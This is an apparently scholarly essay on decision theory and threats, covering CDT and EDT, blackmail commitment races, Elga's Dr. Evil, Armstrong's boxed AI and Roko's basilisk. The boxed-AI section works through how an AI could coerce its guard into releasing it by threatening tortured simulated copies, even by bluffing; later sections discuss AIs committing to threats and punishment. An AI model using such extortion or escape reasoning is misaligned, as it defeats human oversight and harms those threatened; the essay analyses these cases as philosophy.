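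Schwarz accepts that CDT recommends the swap. He blames the loss on the set-up, as causal theorists do in Newcomb's problem, because CDT agents who take A find a penalty in it and EDT agents don't. But both kinds of agent start with the same three boxes and the same right to swap, and CDT still leads its agents to a certain loss. I think this counts heavily against CDT.

### What a predictor can take from each theory

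The seller in the Adversarial Offer could make much more per sale by lowering the prize, since a CDT agent will buy as long as the prize is a little more than twice the price. At 75% accuracy, she could keep, on average, almost half of what he pays, or nearly $500 per sale if each box costs $1,000. If her predictions were perfect, she could keep all of it. She doesn't have to know anything about the buyer's life, and she can repeat the offer with new boxes the next day.

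EDT agents wouldn't buy a box in the Adversarial Offer, but they would pay the predictor who sends the termite letter, and CDT agents wouldn't. Sending the letter requires more than selling the boxes does, because the victim has to be worried about something, the predictor has to find out whether it is true, and people have to trust her to follow her rule. But she can charge almost as much as the disaster would cost. A predictor who knew which theory people followed could send letters to EDT agents and offer boxes to CDT agents. FDT agents would refuse both, but the Bomb case raises objections to FDT.

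Adding up a theory's losses in a few cases is a bad way to choose between theories. Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?*, describes a game in which EDT does worse than a version of CDT that Gallow defends. You see a coin toss and then announce "up" or "down". A demon who has foreseen your strategy, but hasn't seen the coin, tries to guess how it landed. If it landed heads, everyone should say "up". If it landed tails, an EDT agent says "down", because the demon will have foreseen this and she gets 44 units of utility, against an expected 34 for "up". But her announcements then reveal how the coin landed, so she gets 40 for heads and 44 for tails, an average of 42. An agent who follows Gallow's theory says "up" every time, so the demon has to guess. When the coin lands heads and the demon guesses wrong, the agent wins 400, which raises the average to 127.

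If Weatherson cut that prize from 400 to below 60, EDT would do better, although neither agent would have any reason to play differently. He concludes that evidentialists can't defend their theory by citing how much money it makes in Newcomb's problem. The argument against the causal buyer doesn't depend on comparing the two theories' winnings, because the buyer could have kept his dollar by doing nothing, whereas an EDT agent who plays Weatherson's game only wins less than she might have.

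## The Baron and the Countess: when both sides can commit

A blackmailer who can predict you has a large advantage if you can't predict her in return. *The Blackmail Equation* (Armstrong 2010), a LessWrong post based on a model of Yudkowsky's, tells a story in which either side might have that advantage. Baron Chastity and the Countess of Rectitude have had an affair, and the Baron is considering demanding money to keep it secret. If the affair came out, each would lose 100 units of utility. A payment would transfer 10 units from her to him.

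| | She pays | She refuses |
|---|---|---|
| He reveals the affair | Baron −90, Countess −110 | Baron −100, Countess −100 |
| He keeps quiet | Baron +10, Countess −10 | Baron 0, Countess 0 |

Once the Countess has refused, revealing the affair would only hurt the Baron. The blackmailer in Mechanical Blackmail avoided this problem by using a program she couldn't stop. Here the Countess may be able to commit herself too, so the result depends on who commits first.

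### If the Baron commits first

The Baron can choose among four tactics. For each one, he works out what the Countess would do if she knew he had adopted it:

| His tactic | Her best reply | Baron | Countess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reveal only if she pays | Refuse | 0 | 0 |
| Reveal whatever she does | Refuse | −100 | −100 |
| Keep quiet whatever she does | Refuse | 0 | 0 |
| Reveal only if she refuses | Pay | +10 | −10 |

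The Baron commits to the last tactic. The Countess then loses 10 if she pays and 100 if she refuses, so she should pay according to both EDT and CDT.

Because the Countess pays, the Baron never has to carry out the threat. Armstrong points out that it therefore doesn't matter how much carrying it out would hurt him. He could add that he will burn down his palace and boil himself in tar. But the harm to him is irrelevant only if he is certain that she will pay. With the original threat, he would lose 100 units by carrying it out, and he makes a profit as long as fewer than one Countess in 11 refuses. If he would lose 10,000 units, he would make a profit only if fewer than one in 1,001 refused.

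Armstrong calls the Baron's position a "superior epistemic vantage". The Baron chooses his tactic by predicting the Countess's response, while she treats his tactic as a fact she can't change. Newcomb's predictor has the same advantage over the person choosing between one box and both.

### If the Countess commits first

Suppose the Countess commits to never paying, and the Baron finds out before he has committed to anything. Every tactic then either gains him nothing or loses him 100, so he keeps quiet. One commenter under Armstrong's post concludes that whoever precommits first wins.

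But the Countess's commitment has to last. On his blog, the philosopher Alexander Pruss (2015) observes that an agent who adopts a policy of refusing blackmailers could drop it later, and would benefit from doing so once a threat arrived. A Baron who expected the Countess to give up her policy would threaten her anyway.

For her policy of refusal to deter the Baron, he also has to respond to it. If he has already bound himself to reveal the affair unless she pays, regardless of her commitments, her policy makes her lose 100 instead of 10. He can commit to ignoring her refusals just as she can commit to ignoring his threats.

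The Countess's brother, the Archduke, could help by vowing to shoot the Baron if he blackmails her or reveals the affair. But the Baron might already have committed to ignoring the Archduke's threats.

Whether the Countess should commit to refusing depends on what fraction of Barons are stubborn in this way. Suppose the rest threaten only people they expect to pay. If she is willing to pay, she loses 10. If she has committed to refusing, she loses 100 when she meets a stubborn Baron and nothing otherwise, so committing is better if fewer than 10% of Barons are stubborn. Similarly, a Baron who can't tell which Countesses have committed to refusing should commit to his threat if fewer than about 9% of them have.

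Both conditions can hold at once. Suppose each thinks there is a 5% chance that the other has already made a commitment:

Baron's expected gain from committing: 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 4.5

Countess's expected loss if she commits: 0.05 × 100 = 5, compared with 10 if she doesn't

The Baron and the Countess both commit. He makes the threat, she refuses, he reveals the affair, and each loses 100. Each did the arithmetic correctly but underestimated the chance that the other would reason the same way.

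Another commenter under Armstrong's post suggests a more flexible policy. The Countess would pay only blackmailers who would have threatened her even if she had been certain to refuse, and only if nobody had deliberately made them that way. She would then avoid ruin when she met a naturally stubborn blackmailer, and nobody could profit by becoming stubborn to exploit her. To follow this policy, though, she has to know how the Baron became stubborn, and he has good reason to hide it.

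### If each models the other before deciding

Suppose instead that neither will commit before working out what the other will do. The Baron's model of the Countess has to include her model of him, which includes his model of her, and so on. Two simple programs doing this would never finish. Armstrong's versions do finish, but only because the Countess's program treats the Baron's tactic as fixed, which gives him the advantage. They can't both have this advantage, because he would have to be right that she treats his decision as fixed, and she would have to be right that he treats hers as fixed.

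FDT doesn't settle who should give way. An FDT Countess could refuse for the same reason as in Mechanical Blackmail. But an FDT Baron could likewise reason that if his procedure carried out threats, her model of him would too, and she would pay. *The Game Theory of Blackmail*, another LessWrong post, treats blackmail as a game of Chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. In the discussion there, its author argues that when both players are updateless, every game is one of simultaneous choice. Each chooses a whole policy, so it no longer matters who acts first, and they can easily crash because neither swerves.

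### Is it rational to carry out a failed threat?

If both have committed and the Countess has refused, should the Baron reveal the affair? Philosophers debated a similar question about nuclear weapons in the 1970s and 1980s. Kavka (1978), in *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence*, describes a nation that sees the threat of nuclear retaliation as its only reliable protection against a rival. The nation is confident the threat will work, provided it really intends to retaliate. But if the rival attacked anyway, retaliating would kill a huge number of people and protect nobody.

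David Gauthier argued in 1984 that if it is rational to adopt a policy of deterrence, it is also rational to do what the policy requires when deterrence fails. Dworkin (1985), in *Nuclear Intentions*, agreed that if a threat is legitimate, carrying it out needs no separate justification. Kavka and David Lewis thought that it could be right to form an intention to retaliate and wrong to act on it. Lewis (1984), in *Devil's bargains and the real world*, sees no inconsistency here, because forming an intention today and retaliating tomorrow are different acts. He adds that the paradox doesn't arise if retaliation is automatic, because nobody then has to intend it.

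Lewis also considers an argument for Gauthier's view. To form a genuine intention to retaliate, you might have to give yourself a desire to retaliate, and retaliating would then satisfy that desire. Lewis replies that if the desire conflicts with your other desires, this makes retaliation rational only in a minimal sense.

Derek Parfit applied the question to the victim. In a story he retells in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality* (2001), two people on a desert island can't hide their dispositions from each other. One has a bomb that would kill them both. He becomes a "threat-fulfiller", who always carries out his threats, and plans to enslave the other. Her only escape is to become a "threat-ignorer", since he gains nothing by threatening someone who will ignore him. Then, in a careless moment, he threatens to blow them both up unless she hands over a coconut. Parfit thinks it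 was rational for her to acquire the disposition, but it would be irrational to act on it and die.

Gauthier at first accepted that she should refuse. He later said that people need not stick to a disposition once they have learned that acquiring it made their lives worse. To test this, Parfit supposes that ignoring threats once saved her life and that rescuers have just landed, so she will soon be free if she gives up the coconut. Acquiring the disposition made her life better, so under Gauthier's revised rule she should still refuse. Gauthier could say instead that she should act on a disposition only while having it benefits her. But then he would lose his argument for keeping promises, because being trustworthy helps Parfit's hitchhiker in the desert but only costs him money once he is in the city.

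In *Assure and Threaten* (1994), Gauthier gave up his earlier claim that it is rational to carry out failed threats, but he continued to defend keeping promises.

Parfit also shows that you can benefit from a commitment without thinking that the acts it leads to are rational. In an example based on Schelling's work, a robber threatens to kill your children unless you open a safe. You take a drug that makes you temporarily insane, and the robber sees that threats are now useless. While drugged, you burn your manuscripts because you want to preserve them. It was rational to take the drug even though it made you do irrational things like burning the manuscripts.

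On Parfit's view, the Baron and the Countess may each have been right to commit and wrong to keep the commitment. On Gauthier's 1984 view, as in FDT, a good policy can justify an act even if the act does harm when it is carried out. These views disagree about how to judge the Baron and the Countess once both have committed, and settling that disagreement wouldn't prevent them from both committing. Parfit remarks in an earlier version of the island story that the victim escapes only because the man with the bomb hasn't already threatened to ignore any change in her disposition.

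### Why it can pay to know less

The man with the bomb and his victim are in a commitment race, in which each side gains by committing before it learns what the other has committed to. The researcher Daniel Kokotajlo describes the general problem in *The "Commitment Races" problem* (2019). He discusses agents that choose entirely by expected consequences and ignore how a situation came about. He calls them bullies and cowards because they will threaten anyone who might give in and will give in to anyone who has already committed.

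Committing first gives the Baron an advantage only if the Countess finds out before she commits. If he committed last year and she commits today without having heard about it, neither has an advantage over the other. If she has heard, paying will be her best option, so she may be better off not knowing. Soto (2024), in *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, points out that even thinking carefully about what the Baron would do is a rough way of simulating him. A Countess who noticed this might stop thinking and commit at once, even if she had only a vague idea of what he was like.

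A commenter under Kokotajlo's post suggests refusing to look at the other side's commitment. In Chicken, one driver can throw out his steering wheel to show that he won't swerve, but this doesn't help him if the other driver is wearing a blindfold. Kokotajlo replies that wearing a blindfold is also a commitment, because the blindfolded driver has to act on what she already believed.

Yudkowsky points out, in reply to Soto, that an updateless agent can safely read the Baron's letter. Soto agrees but thinks this only moves the problem to an earlier time, when the agent had to decide which information should affect its later choices, using the beliefs it had then. If the Countess was 95% sure at that time that Barons back down, her best policy may have been to refuse to pay no matter what she learned later. A Baron who was equally sure that Countesses pay may have chosen never to back down.

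If the Countess waits to choose her policy until she knows more, she might learn that the Baron has already committed. She can't avoid this problem by learning everything and then deciding what to ignore, because the Baron can still influence that decision if it depends on what she has learned. If it doesn't, she gains nothing from having learned it.

Even agents trying to be fair could end up fighting. Kokotajlo imagines two AIs that each commit early to punishing bullies but have adopted different mathematical definitions of a fair bargain. When they meet years later, each sees the other's reasonable demand as bullying, and they go to war.

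*CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, from the Center on Long-Term Risk, describes a simpler case in which two AIs can each create a successor bound to demand 60% of some resource. If it takes time to check what the other has done, both may lock in the demand before they discover the conflict. They could instead promise to back down if their demands turned out to be incompatible, but each might worry that the other would see this promise and exploit it by demanding more.

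### Would capable agents avoid the race?

Yudkowsky thinks that commitment races happen only between agents that behave foolishly when they meet someone who seems committed. Suppose you and someone else must agree on how to split $10, and you think $5 each is fair. She insists on $6 and will leave you both with nothing if you refuse. In your place, Yudkowsky would accept with a probability of slightly less than five in six. She would then get slightly less than $5 on average, so demanding more would gain her nothing.

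The Countess could use the same method. If she pays with a probability just below 10 in 11, the Baron should expect a small loss from threatening her:

Baron: 10/11 × 10 − 1/11 × 100 = 0

Countess: 10/11 × 10 + 1/11 × 100 = a loss of about 18

She would now lose about 18 on average to a stubborn Baron, instead of 100. This policy is better than always paying if fewer than 55% of Barons are stubborn, whereas always refusing is better than always paying only if fewer than 10% are. The policy works only if the Baron can predict how likely she is to refuse but not what she will do on a given occasion. It also helps less against a blackmailer who has little to lose. If he lost only 1 unit by revealing the affair, she would have to refuse more than 10 times in 11 to make the threat unprofitable.

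Yudkowsky's solution relies on the other side adjusting to your policy. Soto objects that the Baron might expect the Countess to adjust to his. The Baron could commit to punishing any policy that gives him less than he wants, including a policy of sometimes refusing. Yudkowsky doubts that capable agents would compete in this way. If an opponent were foolish enough to try, Yudkowsky would refuse to settle for less than $9 of the $10. Soto answers that this hurts both the opponent and the person who turned down the remaining dollar. He sees no reason to assume that every superintelligence will start with beliefs that lead it to Yudkowsky's idea of fairness.

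Soto thinks there is a less than 50% chance that superintelligences will find it easy to reach good agreements without falling into commitment races. Greater intelligence might not help much, because the other side would be more intelligent too. Similarly, improving a Go program makes it more likely to beat a given human but no more likely to beat a copy of itself.

Wei Dai, who devised updateless decision theory, has thought about the problem since 2009 and isn't sure that it has a good solution even in theory. He doesn't know how to turn Yudkowsky's example into a general rule. He suggests that everyone may just try to win the races as cleverly as they can, with some trading and cooperation along the way. He also worries that AIs might learn how to handle threats by learning from people, who are bad at it. Governments, for example, often negotiate with terrorists.

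Kokotajlo is more hopeful. Most people would probably pay a ransom for a kidnapped relative, he says, yet kidnapping is rare in most countries because governments suppress it. He expects AIs to create similar institutions and to handle threats better than people do. He still considers the problem one of his top priorities, because an AI might make a commitment early, while its beliefs about other agents were crude, and be unable to undo it.

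*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) argues that a superintelligence can think for as long as it likes, provided that it commits before it simulates the other side. Each side would commit to demanding a share of a pie without looking at the other's choice, and to a limited punishment if their demands overlapped. Suppose both demand 51%. Each cuts the other back to 49%, then destroys another half a percentage point of the other's share for every point by which its own final share falls short of 51%. Each ends up with 47%, so only 6% of the pie is wasted.

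This works well only if both sides start with similar ideas about what the other will demand. If both demanded 60%, as in the Center on Long-Term Risk's example, the same rule would leave each with 20% and destroy the remaining 60%. If both demanded two thirds, nothing would be left.

The post initially claimed that avoiding the other side's influence was easy, but its author soon found a potentially fatal flaw. An agent might add an exception to its commitment and give in to anyone who made an unyielding demand before realising that the exception existed. This would save it from some fights without encouraging anyone to make such demands in order to exploit the exception. But an opponent that stubbornly committed without thinking about any of this would get what it wanted. The post now claims only that the punishment rule might stop a small overlap from turning into a disaster.

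## Threats against copies: Dr. Evil and the boxed AI

The Baron and the Countess each know who they are, even if neither can be sure what the other will do. Someone who can copy people can take that knowledge away. If you believe that an exact copy of you exists and will suffer unless it obeys an order, you may have to obey the order yourself, because you might be the copy.

The best-known example comes from Adam Elga's *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief* (2004). Dr. Evil is in an impregnable base on the moon, planning to destroy the Earth. He receives a message from the Philosophy Defense Force, which never sends false or misleading messages. The Force has made a duplicate of him, called Dup, and put it in a replica of the base. Dup's experiences always feel exactly like Dr. Evil's, so Dup is reading the same message. If Dup surrenders within ten minutes, the Force will treat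 him well; otherwise, it will torture him.

Dr. Evil doesn't care what happens to duplicates, so he would ignore the message if he could be certain that he was Dr. Evil. But Elga argues that he should think there is a 50% chance that he is Dup. Suppose that torture would cost him 100 units of utility, and that giving up his plan would cost him 10 if he is Dr. Evil and nothing if he is Dup:

Surrender: 0.5 × 10 = a loss of 5

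Refuse: 0.5 × 100 = a loss of 50

Dr. Evil should surrender according to both EDT and CDT. If he is Dup, refusing is a sign that the Force will torture him and also causes it to do so.

### Why 50%?

Dr. Evil remembers growing up as Dr. Evil, but Dup has the same memories. Elga compares Dr. Evil to O'Leary, who is locked in the boot of his car overnight. O'Leary knows that he will wake briefly at 1:00 and again at 2:00, and that by 2:00 he will have forgotten the first waking. When he wakes at 1:00, he doesn't remember waking earlier, but he can't use that to work out the time, because he won't remember an earlier waking at 2:00 either.

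Elga proposes a principle called Indifference. If you are sure that several people in your world are having experiences that feel exactly like yours, you should give the same probability to being each of them. The principle compares only people in the same possible world, so it doesn't imply that you should be 50% confident that everything you remember is an illusion. That would be a different world from the one you think you live in.

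To defend the principle, Elga imagines a man named Al, who knows that researchers will duplicate him while he sleeps. They also toss a coin that has a 10% chance of landing heads. The coin has no effect on the duplication, so it shouldn't change Al's view of who he is. When he wakes, there are four possibilities:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| He is Al | a | b |
| He is the duplicate | c | d |

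The argument makes three claims about what he should believe:

- The chance of heads is 10%, so a + c = 10%.
- If he learned that he was Al, the chance of heads would still be 10%, so a is 10% of a + b.
- If he learned only that he was either Al with heads or the duplicate with tails, it would still be 10%, so a is 10% of a + d.

The last two claims imply that b = d. Since tails has a 90% chance, b and d are 45% each, which makes a and c 5% each. The chance that he is Al is therefore 50%.

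Only the last claim is controversial. Elga supports it with a version in which just one of the two wakes up. If the coin lands heads, the researchers wake Al and leave the duplicate in a coma. If it lands tails, they do the reverse. Whoever wakes knows that either he is Al and the coin landed heads, or he is the duplicate and it landed tails. Elga thinks he has learned nothing about the coin, so he should still give heads a 10% chance. If he trusted his memories instead, he would conclude that he was Al and that the coin had landed heads. But the duplicate would conclude the same thing, and the duplicate wakes up nine times out of ten.

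### Ignorance and probability

Weatherson's reply, *Should We Respond to Evil With Indifference?* (2005), objects that ignorance doesn't justify an exact probability. A roulette player has good reason to think that the 37 numbers are equally likely, whereas Dr. Evil merely has no idea who he is. He could treat the two possibilities alike by giving each a range, such as 20% to 80%, instead of exactly 50%.

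Weatherson also rejects the argument about the coma. Suppose Mack rolls a fair die to decide which of six horses to back. You know nothing about the horses, but you know that the die had a one in six chance of landing on two. You then hear Mack celebrating a win, so you know that the die landed on two if and only if horse two won. You can't say how likely horse two was to win, so you can no longer say how likely it is that the die landed on two. In the same way, the man who wakes up learns that the coin landed heads if and only if he is Al. If he can't say how likely he is to be Al, he can't keep his probability for heads at exactly 10%. This is a strong objection, because keeping the 10% makes sense only if he already thinks he was equally likely to be either man, which is what the argument is supposed to prove.

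The principle also causes trouble when there are infinitely many duplicates. In one of Weatherson's stories, Dr. Evil has made endless copies of a woman named Morgan and will wipe each one's memory every fifty years forever. Her left leg bears her number among the copies, and her right leg bears the number of times he has wiped her memory. If she looked at her left leg first and saw 57, Indifference would make her certain that the number on her right leg was higher, because only 58 possible numbers are 57 or lower, while infinitely many are higher. The same would be true of any number she saw. But if she looked at her right leg first, she would be certain that the number on her left leg was higher. Weatherson doesn't consider this argument conclusive, since the usual rules of probability are themselves disputed in infinite cases.

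None of this helps Dr. Evil much. With the figures above, surrendering is better as long as the chance that he is Dup is more than one in 11, so a range from 20% to 80% leads to the same choice as 50%. Even if the range ran from 0% to 100%, a cautious man who judged each option by its worst case would surrender, because torture is worse than giving up his plan. He could safely refuse only if he had evidence that he was Dr. Evil. Some philosophers think he does, because they hold that a person's evidence depends partly on their actual connection to the world, and Dr. Evil's memories really are of his own life. But Dup would be just as confident that he was Dr. Evil, and the Force would torture him for refusing.

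Elga is uneasy about the conclusion for another reason. Dr. Evil could have protected himself by filling his base with brains in vats, each having the same experiences as him and each facing torture if it surrendered. With 99 such brains, there would be 101 candidates for who he was:

Surrender: 99/101 × 100 + 1/101 × 10 = a loss of about 98

Refuse: 1/101 × 100 = a loss of about 1

Dr. Evil would now refuse. The Force could respond by making thousands of duplicates, and he could then make millions. Elga argues that Dr. Evil could not escape the doubt by remembering that he had built the brains himself, because he can learn from this memory what Dr. Evil did, but not that he is Dr. Evil.

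### The AI in the box

Armstrong published a version with an AI in 2010. In it, Dave is guarding an AI that can communicate only through a text terminal. After failing to persuade him to release it, the AI says it will create several million conscious copies of him and put them in exactly the situation he was in five minutes ago. It will torture every copy that refuses to release it, for what will feel like a thousand years. It then asks Dave how certain he is that he is outside the box.

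Suppose that Dave believes the AI and cares only about himself. If there are N copies, Indifference puts the chance that he is one of them at N/(N + 1). Let T be how bad the torture would be for him, and R how badly he would suffer if he were the original and released the AI. A copy that agrees to release the AI escapes torture and changes nothing outside the box. The expected losses are:

Release: R / (N + 1)

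Refuse: N × T / (N + 1)

Releasing the AI is better for him if N × T is greater than R.

| Number of copies | Chance that Dave is a copy | How bad release must be for him before he should refuse |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | As bad as the torture |
| 9 | 90% | 9 times as bad |
| 1,000,000 | 99.9999% | A million times as bad |

Following CDT protected people from the termite letter, but it doesn't protect Dave, because if he is a copy, refusing to release the AI will cause it to torture him.

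Dave probably isn't sure the AI is telling the truth. Suppose he thinks there is a one in a thousand chance that it has made a million copies of him, and that otherwise it has made none. Indifference doesn't determine how likely he is to be a copy, because it doesn't compare people in different possible worlds. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* describes two rival rules for such cases. Under "halfing", the chance that the copies exist stays at one in a thousand, so the chance that he is one of them is about 0.1%. Under "thirding", a possible world counts for more if it contains more people in his position. A one in a thousand chance of a million copies gives an average of 1,000 copies per original, so the chance that he is a copy is about 99.9%.

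If Dave follows halfing, he should refuse unless the torture would be about a thousand times as bad for him as releasing the AI. If he follows thirding, the AI can offset Dave's doubt by claiming to have made more copies, unless his trust in the claim falls as fast as the claimed number rises.

### Caring about the copies or the outside world

If Dave cares about each copy as much as himself, the threshold stays the same as long as he doesn't know whether he is the original or a copy. Under EDT, he expects everyone in his position to make the same choice, so refusing would mean N people being tortured and releasing the AI would mean one release. He again compares N × T with R. Under CDT, he considers only what his own choice would cause, but he makes the same comparison because he is N times as likely to be a copy as the original.

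But if Dave cares about the copies, he might give in even if he knows that he is the original. If refusing would cause the AI to torture them, he would face an ordinary hostage-taker, and EDT and CDT would agree. Suppose instead that each copy's fate depends on its own choice, and that the copies have all chosen already. Under CDT, Dave refuses because he can no longer help them. Under EDT, refusing would be evidence that the copies had refused too, so he releases the AI if N × T is greater than R. This case has the same structure as the termite letter, with the copies' suffering in place of the termites.

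Caring about the outside world weakens the threat, because a copy can't affect anything there. If the outside world is all Dave cares about, he can choose as though he were the original and refuse, however many copies there are. If he also cares about the torture, his choice should depend on the number of copies. Suppose releasing the AI would kill eight billion people, and torturing one copy for a thousand years is as bad as a thousand deaths. He should then refuse if there are a million copies, since torturing them would be as bad as a billion deaths. With ten million copies, the torture would be as bad as ten billion deaths, so he should release the AI, provided it would leave the copies alone once free.

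### Should Dave believe the AI?

To copy Dave, the AI would need to know his mind in great detail. Neal thinks that simulating a person's thoughts would require very precise measurements of the person's brain and body, as well as a reproduction of the room. Quantum physics rules out a perfect copy, and for some people even a small error could change the decision. An AI that has only read what Dave typed has far less information than this. This kind of threat would be more plausible against another AI, since AIs are much easier to copy.

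The AI would also need a lot of computing power. A million copies living through the same five minutes would have about nine and a half years of experience in total. Torturing each copy for a thousand years would require simulating a billion years of experience, and the AI may have little time to do it because Dave may be about to switch the machine off.

The AI could save effort by inventing guards. Indifference wouldn't apply to them, because their experiences would differ from Dave's. But if Dave knew that a million of them were sitting at invented terminals, he would have reason to wonder whether he was one.

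Dave can't easily check whether he is a copy. He could ask the AI to do something that it couldn't do from inside a box, such as turning the walls of his room green. But nothing would happen whether he is the original or a copy, because an AI that wants its copies to stay unsure will make their rooms behave like the real one. The AI can't easily prove that the copies exist either, since it might be able to display the same evidence on the terminal without creating them. Elga avoids this difficulty by assuming that the Force never lies. Armstrong suggests considering a case in which you know from the AI's design that it is trustworthy.

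Without such a guarantee, the AI would do better to bluff. Dave's choice depends on what he believes, and he can't see what is happening inside the machine, so the AI gains nothing by making the copies or torturing those that refuse. Similarly, the man who threatens the farmer has no reason to burn the barn after a refusal, although the farmer would notice the fire. And if the AI really could run accurate copies of Dave, it could try a million different arguments on them and use the one that worked best.

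Suppose Dave is known to switch off any AI that threatens him. As in Mechanical Blackmail, an AI that can foresee this has no reason to threaten him or make millions of copies of him, unless it has committed itself to punishing refusal anyway.

To find out how Dave would respond, the AI may have to run a copy of him and threaten it. If the AI keeps its word, it will torture that copy for refusing, so a policy of refusing protects the original at the copy's expense. If Dave always refuses and the AI's test is reliable, only the test copy ever hears the threat, and if that copy cares only about himself, he has every reason to give in.

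### Can the same doubt rescue causal decision theory?

If Newcomb's predictor works by simulating people, then a CDT agent looking at the boxes should wonder whether he is the simulation. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *Dude, it’s like you read my mind* (2005), used this idea to argue for taking one box, and Neal did so the following year. Suppose the agent thinks there is a 50% chance that he is the simulation, and wants the real person to get as much money as possible. If he is the simulation, taking one box causes the predictor to put in the million. If he is the real person, it costs him $1,000:

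Advantage of taking one box: 0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500

He would take one box even if the chance that he was the simulation were only slightly above 0.1%. CDT and EDT would then agree.

CDT and EDT agents would still disagree about other predictors. Neal imagines a town of Norwegians and Italians where the predictor is right 80% of the time, perhaps by looking at church membership, library loans or bowling scores. The predictor hasn't simulated anyone, so a CDT agent takes both boxes, while an EDT agent takes one. Neal thinks taking both is correct in this case, and also when the predictor uses a simulation that isn't conscious.

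*Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* examines whether CDT agents could always choose the policy that looks best in advance if they had suitable beliefs about who they are. In one example, Dorothea must decide whether to betray her twin, Theodora, who will face the same decision twice and forget the first time. Given one assumption about how closely their choices match, CDT allows the best policy if Dorothea thinks she has a one in seven chance of being the real Dorothea and is otherwise one of six simulations, three for each of Theodora's decisions. These beliefs give the right answer, but Theodora is a person and isn't running any simulations.

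The paper shows that similar beliefs can be found whenever the other party's behaviour changes smoothly with the agent's probability of choosing an act. It also proves that no reasonable theory of self-locating belief will always work if that behaviour can jump. "Reasonable" here means that you think you might be any exact copy of you that has a chance of existing, and never think you might be in a situation that has no chance of arising.

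Even when the method works, CDT may allow a bad policy as well as the best one. In Mechanical Blackmail, for example, suppose the blackmailer predicts the victim's choice by simulating him as he reads the letter, and both he and the simulation care about the real victim's money. If he expects to pay, there is a 50% chance that he is the real victim, in which case refusing would cost him $999,000. If he is the simulation, refusing would save the real victim only $1,000. So he pays. But if he is certain to refuse, the real victim will never get a letter, so anyone reading one must be the simulation. Paying would then cause the blackmailer to start the program, and the real victim would refuse and lose $1,000,000. So he refuses. Doubt about whether he is the real victim can therefore keep a CDT agent refusing, but it doesn't give him a reason to refuse if he expects to pay.

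Carlsmith thinks that CDT is wrong and that this kind of doubt can't save it, partly because taking one box attracts him even without the doubt. He imagines practising with play money and finding the opaque box full every time he takes it alone and empty every time he takes both. After enough practice, he would feel that he could decide what was in the box, without asking whether he was a simulation. He admits that this is most convincing if the predictor can foresee even the strangest ways of choosing.

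He also describes two identical AIs in identical rooms. Each can either send the other $1,000,000 or take $1,000 for itself, and each cares only about its own money. They are certain to make the same choice, so if both send the money, both get a million. But a CDT agent can't cause the other AI to send anything, so two CDT agents each take the $1,000. Being unsure which AI it is doesn't change an agent's choice, because the same reasoning applies to both. The AIs might also be sure which one they are, because they wear different-coloured hats, for example, and still be very likely to choose alike.

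Carlsmith's simplest objection, which also came up in the Bomb case, is that a selfish simulation has no reason to help the real person. If the agent is the simulation, and the predictor will shut him down as soon as he has chosen, he gets nothing either way. If he is the real person, taking both boxes earns him an extra $1,000. With a 50% chance of each, taking both is better by $500 on average, so a selfish CDT agent still takes both. The boxed AI threatens to torture the copies themselves, so its threat doesn't depend on their caring about anyone else. A selfish CDT agent who thought he might be a simulation would therefore release the AI, but in Newcomb's problem he would still take both boxes and get only $1,000.

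## Roko's basilisk: a threat from an AI that does not yet exist

The boxed AI can talk to Dave and see what he decides. Roko's basilisk, by contrast, is a thought experiment about an AI that nobody has built or heard from. According to the argument, people have a reason to fear it because they can work out how it would treat them.

In July 2010, a LessWrong user called Roko imagined a superintelligent AI that pursued what humanity would want if people were wiser and better informed. Such an AI could do a great deal of good, so the sooner it existed, the better. Roko suggested that it might therefore have committed itself to punishing people who had known about threats to humanity's survival but had not spent all their spare income on reducing them. According to Alignment Forum's *Roko's basilisk*, he was arguing against building such an AI, though some readers later thought he was promoting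 it. The argument is named after the basilisk, a mythical reptile that could kill with a glance, because merely hearing the argument would supposedly put you in danger.

Yudkowsky, who founded LessWrong, called Roko an idiot, deleted the post and banned discussion of it for five years. He wrote then that only people who thought about a superintelligence in sufficient detail could give it a motive to carry out the threat, and he doubted that anyone foolish enough to try knew enough to do so. The ban led outsiders to assume that LessWrong's users believed the argument, though the users had generally rejected it. Yudkowsky later said he had never thought Roko's version was right but had worried that some other version might work. In 2014 he wrote that, as far as he could tell, nobody on Earth knew enough to set themselves up for this kind of blackmail even if they wanted to. RationalWiki's *Roko's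 basilisk* quotes him as giving "probability ~0" to a friendly AI torturing people who didn't help it exist. He also called removing the post a huge mistake.

### The person's decision

The argument has four steps:

1. A future AI would prefer that people had built it sooner.
2. People today can foresee what such an AI would do.
3. The AI would punish anyone who foresaw it and did not help.
4. People who expect this will help, so the AI will exist sooner.

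The third step depends on the fourth. Unless the AI enjoys revenge, it has a reason to punish people only if the prospect of punishment makes them help. But by the time it can punish anyone, they have already helped or failed to help. So what a person should do now is a separate question from what the AI should do later.

For the person, any punishment would be a later effect of not helping, so EDT and CDT do much the same sum. Suppose that helping would cost you 10 units of utility and the punishment would cost you a million. Let q be the chance that the AI will punish you if you don't help, and suppose that it never punishes helpers:

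Help: a loss of 10

Don't help: a loss of q × 1,000,000

Under both theories, you should help if q is more than one in 100,000, though they can differ slightly on the value of q. If many people reason as you do, your refusal is evidence that they will refuse too, which may mean that nobody builds the AI. EDT counts this in favour of refusing, while CDT counts only the difference that your own help would make.

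Before the AI can punish you, someone has to build a superintelligence, it has to adopt this policy, and it has to find out that you knew about it and didn't help. If you have died by then, it can punish only a copy of you, which raises the questions about identity that Dr. Evil faced. Rapid progress in AI makes it more likely that someone will build a superintelligence, but not necessarily that it will adopt this policy.

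*(Why) Does the Basilisk Argument fail?* suggests that you might already be one of the copies. If one person in 10,000 thinks about the basilisk in an ordinary world, but almost everyone does in a universe full of such copies, then thinking about it is evidence that you are in the second kind of universe. This evidence multiplies the odds by about 10,000, but if they started at one in a trillion, they rise only to one in 100 million. AIs would fill a universe with these copies only if they had a reason to carry out the threat.

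### The AI's decision

A CDT AI has no such reason to punish people, because punishing them would use up resources and could not change what they did before it existed. An EDT AI that knows its own history wouldn't punish anyone either. It already knows who helped and when people built it, so punishing them would give it no good news about the past.

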